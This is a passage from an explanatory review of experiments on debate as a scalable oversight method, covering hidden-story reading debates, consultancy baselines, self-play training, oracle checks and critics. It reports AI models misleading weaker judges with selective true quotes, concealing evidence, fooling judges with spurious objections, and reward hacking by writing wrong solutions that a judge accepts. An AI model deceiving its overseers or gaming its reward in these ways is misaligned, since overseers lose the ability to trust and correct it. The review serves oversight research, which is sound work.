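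In a second version, the scoring encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Their final judgements were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% of the time with them, and the two error rates were also nearly equal. None of these differences was statistically significant. Poor writing does not obviously explain the lack of improvement, since reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

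### Experienced human debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, allowed the judge to prolong the debate, and recruited people used to arguing. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates from the NYU debate team, and participants served as both debaters and judges. The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 argued before the same human judges.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) |
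|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human speakers, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

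The 10-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after an adjustment for differences between judges). The two protocols also didn't run over the same period. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 was arguing. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also worse than people at misleading judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

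Judge accuracy was higher in debate when skilled humans argued instead of GPT-4 (84% versus 78%), but lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that as debaters become more capable, debate will improve and consultancy will get worse. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this was a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

### Selecting more persuasive arguments

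In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described an early experiment in which language models learned by reinforcement learning to debate QuALITY questions in a single turn. The judges were also language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this training did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

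Khan and colleagues selected arguments instead of training debaters. In their main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Each debate lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant could write up to 300. Software marked a quote as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes.

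They tested the protocols on model judges and on 21 people, who made 953 judgements about 47 questions.

| What the judge has | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% or more (earlier readers) |

The 60% accuracy for people who saw only the question comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is a rough baseline. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable, and debate's 10-point lead with human judges matches the one Michael and colleagues found.

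The model judge's 22-point lead is harder to interpret. Arnesen and colleagues point out that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer, so a judge who agrees with 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time. Much of the lead could therefore come from the judge's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, which can't decide the outcome when two speakers disagree.

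Human judges also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. In debates without questions from the judge, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the debated questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

To study persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters based on several models. They rated each with the chess Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5 choosing from 16 had −60, so the stronger debater would be expected to win about 76% of the time.

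Almost every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. In consultancy, by contrast, selecting for persuasiveness helped the dishonest side more, and accuracy fell.

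The result matters for training because anyone can tell which debater won without knowing the right answer. If winning correlates with being right, rewarding wins should make verdicts more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues caution that the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters they tested, which were at GPT-4 level.

### Debaters trained by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues tested that prediction by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates against itself. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier human and GPT-4 debates. Then, at each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each. The reward for each speech was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer.

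The training method was a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. Ordinary DPO uses only the information about which output was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the first speech led to a final confidence of r₁ and the second to r₂, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

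If the judge ended at 60% after one speech and 50% after the other, the target was 67%. If she ended at 90% and 50%, the target was 94%. A speech that barely helped therefore had little influence on the model.

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time before the experiment, so the researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. They then froze it, as in the image experiments, while the debaters and a separate set of consultants trained against it.

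On 433 test questions, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the course of debate training (p < 10⁻⁶). The trained debater beat an earlier version of itself that had learned only by imitation 82.5% of the time. Consultants also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy with them did not change.

By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this result was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches was repeated from their first. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, a judge that neither group had trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

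### Why the first experiments found no benefit

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why their result differs from the two earlier ones. First, their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect that the other debater might expose a lie. Second, their judges could ask questions. Third, their judges could not read the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

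Later results make the first two reasons less likely. Khan and colleagues fixed the length of their debates and found the same 10-point lead among human judges. Those judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions on their behalf. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after single-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, as after two-turn debates.

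That leaves the hidden story and a change in the comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had passages from both sides with judges who had the same passages plus arguments. The later studies compared debate between two opposing speakers with consultancy, in which a single speaker was dishonest half the time. Judges in consultancy lacked the other side's evidence, which judges in the earlier baseline had.

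These results don't necessarily conflict. In the earlier experiments, the debaters' arguments added little for a judge who saw selected evidence from both sides and could skim the story. In the later ones, a judge who couldn't read the story did better with two opposing speakers than with one. Khan and colleagues also found something close to the earlier pattern in their own design. A model judge that saw only the debaters' quotes was much more accurate than one that saw both the quotes and the arguments. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because a debate of quotes alone would be unnatural for people to read.

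### True quotes that mislead

A verified quote proves only that certain words appear in the story, but even this helps the judge a lot. When Khan and colleagues let speakers argue without quoting anything, the model judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy.

A genuine quote can still point to the wrong answer. One question used by Michael and colleagues is about *The Cool War*, a story in which Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater could quote Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge, who had also overlooked part of the honest debater's evidence, gave the wrong answer a 70% probability.

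The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov, who has stolen an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. Other quotes showed that the authorities had found the invoice and arrested the Cubans, who said that a Russian had framed them. Each quote showed its position in the text, so the judge could see that these events came after the sale. She ended the debate 99% confident in the right answer.

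In a consultancy on the same question, a human consultant defended the wrong answer using the same conversation about the arms sale. No opponent was there to bring up the invoice, and the judge did not reach the right answer.

Consultancy typically fails this way. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in human consultancies to hidden evidence. That is only about 13 cases, but the larger study by Khan and colleagues had a similar result. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. When a consultant presents no evidence against his own answer, the judge can't tell whether he is hiding it or there is none.

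Judges' questions help only to a degree. Participants in the NYU experiments noted that when a judge asks for evidence on the other side, a dishonest consultant can reply that the story contains none. Judges developed countermeasures that sometimes worked, such as asking the consultant to extend a particular quote or to quote from the beginning and end of the story. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when the body of evidence is larger or the expert is better at concealing things.

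In debates, the usual failure is that the honest debater doesn't find or use the best passage. This contributed to 46% of the errors in human debates at NYU and 67% of those in the study by Khan and colleagues. NYU judges also made avoidable mistakes. In 38% of the wrong verdicts they missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% they ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

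Some correct answers are hard to support with quotes. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed. The correct answer is that it is taking them to its masters, and the wrong one is that it is taking them to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The best argument against the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no short quote can prove that. A judge who can't search the text can only notice that the debater arguing for bounty hunters hasn't quoted any mention of them. Khan and colleagues found that 26% of the errors in their debates involved answers that were difficult to demonstrate with quotes.

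### Finding evidence or judging it

The main objection to this research, which Elasky and colleagues also raise, is that debate may help only by revealing hidden evidence, not by making the judge better at weighing it. Several results from the hidden-text studies suggest this. Selected passages helped the earliest judges, but arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 human judges, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Stronger debaters quoted more verified text, and trained debaters learned to quote more.

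Arnesen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy. In the single form, the judge reads one consultant's argument. In the ensembled form, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the results. In the double form, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote.

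| Protocol | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A verdict on each side | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | Replies, and training against an opponent | 77% |

Averaging works because it cancels a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. Suppose she gives answer A an 80% probability after hearing the consultant for A, and answer B a 70% probability after hearing the consultant for B. If she judges the two separately, she agrees with both consultants and is right in one of the two cases. Her probabilities for A are 80% and 30%, which average 55%, so the combined verdict is A.

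Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate therefore appear before either side responds to the other. The remaining two may not come from rebuttal either, because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, while the debaters had trained against one. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that the judge used refutations, although refutation was the original reason for expecting debate to work.

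But their debater was a small model, and rebuttal may matter more with better debaters. On a five-point scale, judges at NYU rated human debaters at 2.5 and GPT-4 at 1.6 for how well they engaged with their opponent's arguments.

The same comparison also gives some evidence against the objection. A judge in double consultancy sees no more of the story than the two separate verdicts in ensembled consultancy draw on, yet she is 3 points more accurate. Seeing the two cases side by side seems to improve her judgement slightly by helping her weigh them.

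Judges at NYU were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8%, so the amount of evidence can't explain debate's advantage either. An opponent adds the evidence that a dishonest speaker would leave out. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent also makes unsupported claims more believable, because the judge can expect the opponent to challenge a false one. Both effects require an opponent who knows the text, so a simple search tool might not replace one. A cleaner test would give the judge as many quotes as a debate does, but have a neutral reader choose them.

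Results from pooled verdicts also hint that missing quotes aren't the only limit on accuracy. When Khan and colleagues combined several human verdicts on the same question, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling may have corrected individual judges' mistakes, which would mean that the evidence was often sufficient. It may also have made up for weak arguments in particular debates, and the researchers leave this open.

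The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it first appears, because they are not fully independent. All of them use QuALITY, and Samuel Bowman is an author of both early experiments, the NYU study and the one by Khan and colleagues. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge and debaters partly on data from those two experiments. Kenton and colleagues, working separately, found a similar advantage on reading questions, but not on other kinds of task.

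Part of the honest side's advantage may also be unrelated to debate, because the models may have been reluctant or unpractised liars. Their makers had trained them to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so they adjusted the prompts to reduce this. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 8B are also several generations old, and a more capable model could find dishonest strategies that neither they nor the student debaters discovered. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and note that reading the transcripts can't rule it out because it is hard to tell which lies a better liar would have tried.

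## What changes when the judge can see or check more

An experimenter can hide the whole text from the judge, let the judge check a few facts, or show the judge everything the debaters see. If debate helps mainly by bringing out hidden evidence, its advantage should shrink as the judge can see or check more of the text.

### A few questions to an oracle

In April 2026, an experimenter published a forum post about debates in which the judge could check a limited number of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions that require combining several facts about them. One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. The right answer is that it strengthened the economy by forcing the state to develop iron smelting, and the wrong answer is that iron was a costly, inferior substitute.

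Two copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds, and both could see the description. The judge couldn't, but it could query an oracle, another copy of the same model, to check whether the description supported a given assertion. The oracle returned "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

Each question produced three debates, or 318 in all. Both judges ruled on them with 0, 1, 2 and 5 questions allowed, and the 70B judge also ruled on 39 debates with 20 questions. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

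| Judge | 0 questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The 70B judge made 6 mistakes with no checks and 28 with one, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The evidence for the 8B judge is weaker. Its mistakes rose from 59 to 68 with one question, which could easily be chance, and to 83 with two. The perfect score with 20 questions is also weak evidence, because a judge that errs in 1.9% of debates would get 39 in a row right almost half the time.

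The experimenter then read the debates that a judge got right when it couldn't question the oracle and wrong when it could. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater, and the oracle had called it false. In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer.

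The experimenter suspects the oracle's mistakes are a problem with the experiment rather than with debate. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no". A judge misled by irrelevant facts is making a reasoning error, and the larger judge made it less often. But people also tend to trust a speaker whose facts check out, so greater ability may not remove this error completely.

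An unreliable oracle shouldn't hurt a judge who knows how much to trust it. Without questions, the 70B judge was right in 312 debates and wrong in 6, odds of 52 to 1. Suppose an unfavourable answer from the oracle is ten times as likely when the judge has picked the wrong side. In a typical debate, that answer should reduce the odds to about 5 to 1, so the judge should keep its verdict. When it changes its verdict instead, it overreacts in the way Whitmeyer's updating rules describe.

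The judge was also surprisingly accurate to begin with, given that it knew nothing about the invented worlds. The experimenter wonders whether the 70B debater was too weak to build a convincing false case. In the one debate published with the post, the dishonest debater admits that iron output had overtaken bronze and only calls the fact misleading. A judge has little to look up when both sides accept the main facts. Checks might be more useful against a better liar, who might deny those facts.

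### Showing the judge the whole problem

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues compared tasks with and without a hidden text. It used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these, called "closed", covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth combined text and images.

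Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and four models that are now several generations old were the judges. Each judge also answered the questions alone, without the article. The table compares debate with this baseline.

| Judge | Article hidden | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
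| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so it didn't resemble a weak supervisor. For these two judges, debate had a small benefit or none on closed tasks. On questions with images, debate did not differ significantly from the judge working alone (p = 0.11).

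Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic questions in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the cause was the judge's own faulty logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use it. A debater can supply a missing passage by quoting it, but repeating an inference may not help a judge who can't follow it.

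The debaters' skill also made little difference on closed tasks, whereas stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when judges depended on them for the text. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found something similar with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. As models became generally more capable, they became better judges but hardly more successful debaters. That is encouraging for oversight, but their simple version of debate assumes that the debaters really do argue against each other.

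Kenton and colleagues suspect that training also put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models on answering questions directly, so models are less familiar with judging a debate. Asking the judges to reason step by step before their verdict tended to make them less accurate. The researchers suggest that weak judges may then have relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

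### The consultant who is wrong half the time

Debate beat consultancy on the closed tasks, but the setup of the comparison favours debate. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, however capable the consultant is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the usual result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

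One remedy, which Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, is to let the model choose which answer to defend. They approximated this by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In their open debate, one debater defends the model's preferred answer and an opponent defends the other. The model preferred the right answer on 88% of reading questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

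Debate's lead in average accuracy then disappeared. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with open debate.

The average conceals a trade-off. When the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges caught the mistake much more often in debate. When it had chosen the right one, they were somewhat more likely to reject it. Suppose, for illustration, that these are a judge's chances of a correct verdict:

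| | Model argues for the right answer | Model argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90% | 20% |
| Debate | 80% | 50% |

If the model is wrong half the time, the judge is right 65% of the time with debate and 55% with consultancy. If the model is wrong only 16% of the time, consultancy does better, by about 79% to 75%, even though the judge is no better or worse at spotting errors. Kenton and colleagues care most about the cases where the model is wrong, because training could reinforce those mistakes.

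Letting models choose creates a different problem, because the result then depends on how honest today's models are. Pallavi Sudhir and her co-authors imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so this judge would be right just as often without providing any oversight.

They propose measuring how much an agent gains by telling the truth. Let p be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and q the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

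log p − log q.

If a truthful agent brings the judge to 80% confidence in its answer (p) and a lying agent brings the judge to 60% confidence in its answer (q), the difference ln p − ln q is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everyone, p and q are both 1 and the difference is zero.

They tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 as the agents. Some of the Claude agents had a calculator and the judge did not, but the judge saw the whole problem. For the experiment they replaced logarithms with a quadratic score, which reduces the measure to 2(p − q), so the maximum is 2.

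| Protocol | Agent score difference | p − q |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate scored highest, but only modestly above the judge working alone. The judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 84% to 86% after a debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and meant as a demonstration.

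Consultancy was much worse than either. They think this is because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. Different instructions could also explain part of the gap. The consultants' prompt said that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The agents who gave a single argument got the debaters' prompt, which told them to expect an opponent.

### Critics that are free to agree

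Elasky and colleagues went further and let each model choose its position. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the critic's reasons, and decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

They tested this on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics.

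Because proposers were right more often than wrong, a judge could score well just by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each class of verdict ("correct" and "incorrect"), precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the solutions in that class that the judge identifies. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

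and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In one setting, a judge who approved everything would have been right 60.8% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 would be only 0.378.

The table gives macro-F1 for four formats. In "answer alone", the judge sees the proposer's solution without any further argument.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
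|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
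| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings on code and logic, and had no measurable effect in the other two. The 7-point gain comes from rerunning the larger Qwen pairing with a simpler judge prompt; the original gain was 14 points. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. They approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often.

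Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that have to hold for debate to help:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone. In the two pairings without a benefit, critic and judge were about equal.
- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Where debate helped, judges had worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. With a critic present, the figure was 16% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge and 25% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge. Both had checked more than 60% of the time without one.

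Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairings where debate failed, so that advantage doesn't explain why debate worked in some pairings and not others. But both conditions failed to hold in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

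A single critique brought almost all of the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, judges who saw one critique agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the coding problems. The benefit therefore came from an independent check, rather than from more argument or a longer exchange.

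### Critics that are rewarded for winning

A commenter on the forum post, who had worked on adversarial debate, objected that this format is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to a debate. The critic gives an honest opinion, which the judge may simply adopt, rather than trying to defeat the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the format isn't adversarial.

Some of their own figures support the objection. The larger Qwen judge correctly identified 87.5% of coding solutions when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is probably because harder problems mislead both critics and judges. Even so, they concede that the judge was probably mostly accepting the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check everything. They also found that the same judge nearly always worked through the problem, which seems inconsistent with this, but a judge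 may go through the steps of a check and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts evenly. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect accounts for only about 1 of the 14 points that the larger Qwen pairing gained on code. They also reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by about 11 points for both pairings on logic, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing on code, 2.5 for the same pairing on maths and 5 for gpt-oss on maths. The other three accuracy changes were not statistically significant.

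*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model's verdicts in place of people's ratings. The proposer's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, which gave the critic an incentive to win. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. It saw the question, the full visible solution and the critique.

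Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

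Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2 extra points. On a task without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. If accuracy stays near its peak, the timing matters less.

This benefit depended on restricting what the judge could read. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept critics from fully explaining complicated errors. These preliminary runs give some evidence that a word limit is a useful safeguard.

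Longer exchanges may also be more useful in training than they were in Elasky and colleagues' tests. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the model exploited it sooner, but letting the proposer answer the critique made up for the weaker judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a less favourable result from a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026). Training with debate also made proposers more accurate in that study, but critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that the problems were easier and that the model could mostly solve them before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting how much it could reason before answering.

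### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who can see the whole problem may have opinions about it. The judges in the hidden-story debates mostly had none, and Michael and colleagues warned that they hadn't tested debate with judges who have strong opinions or are prone to confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, raises the same concern about scalable oversight in general and reanalyses earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple protocol.

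Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied this with human and model judges, whom they divided by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. Carro and colleagues used a similar division, but showed each human judge only one debate so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. About half of their judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debate then concerned a narrower claim, such as one about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s.

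More than half of the human judges' improvement, from 41.3% to 57.6%, only brought them up to the 50% expected from guessing. A separate group scored about the same before consultancy (51.3%) as after it (48.8%). The consultants again had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With about a hundred people in each condition, the 9-point gap between the two final scores could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave model judges a belief by stating it in their instructions. The table shows the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.

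| Belief given to the judge | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

Debate made this judge slightly more likely to keep the belief it had been given, whether or not that belief was true. The judge saw both cases and could pick the one that matched this belief. A single consultant corrected some of the judge's errors but caused others.

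This pattern didn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given a false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures also may not reflect how models treat real convictions, because a model that keeps a belief stated in its instructions may only be following them.

### How much of the advantage is left

When the judge sees everything, the most demanding test of debate is to compare it with a judge who works alone. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, full debate beat showing the judge only the answer by 15 to 19 points of macro-F1 in three of the eight pairings, and by 5 points in the larger Qwen pairing on maths. In the other four, full debate ranged from 1 point better to 5 points worse.

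Some of these results look better than they are because they compare debate with consultancy. The gpt-oss pairing on maths scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than with the answer alone. The gap arose because the consultant's advocacy lowered the judge's score from 0.750 with the answer alone to 0.682.

Earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako had mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the debaters' answers worked at least as well as either. Judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong, and the debate transcripts made this worse. Debate may hurt the smallest judges most. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, it reduced Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

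Debate still outperforms a consultant who has to defend an assigned answer, but that is the easiest baseline to beat. When the model chose its own answer in the 2024 experiments, debate no longer raised average accuracy, though it exposed more of the model's mistakes. Compared with a judge working alone, the gain ranges from zero to almost 20 points of macro-F1, and the large gains occur when a capable judge hears from a better-informed critic. In training, where the proposer learns to exploit the judge, a critic is useful even if it adds only 2 points to the best accuracy.

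Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with a definite answer that experimenters could check. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complicated for the judge to follow, leaving a stalemate. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study debates with no fixed structure in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could also find a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confound in an experiment, but haven't tested this.

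## How little a judge needs to read in theory

In the experiments described so far, the judge read the whole transcript, though it sometimes contained only four cells of an image or a few quotes. Theorists conclude that if both debaters argue as well as possible, a judge can decide correctly after reading almost nothing, provided that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument.

### Halving a claim

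Suppose Alice claims that a company's accounts are correct, and Bob says they contain a mistake. Alice's claim depends on 1,048,576 facts, one for each payment. The judge can look up any single payment but doesn't have time to check them all, so in each round Bob picks the half of the disputed payments that he says contains the mistake.

| Round | Payments still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 |
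| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the judge checks the one payment that remains. If Alice's claim is true, she wins whichever payment Bob leads the judge to, because every payment is correct. If the claim is false and Bob knows where a mistake is, he keeps choosing the half that contains it, and the judge finds it in the final check. A judge working alone would have to check 524,288 payments for an even chance of finding a single mistake. Doubling the number of payments adds only one round to the debate.

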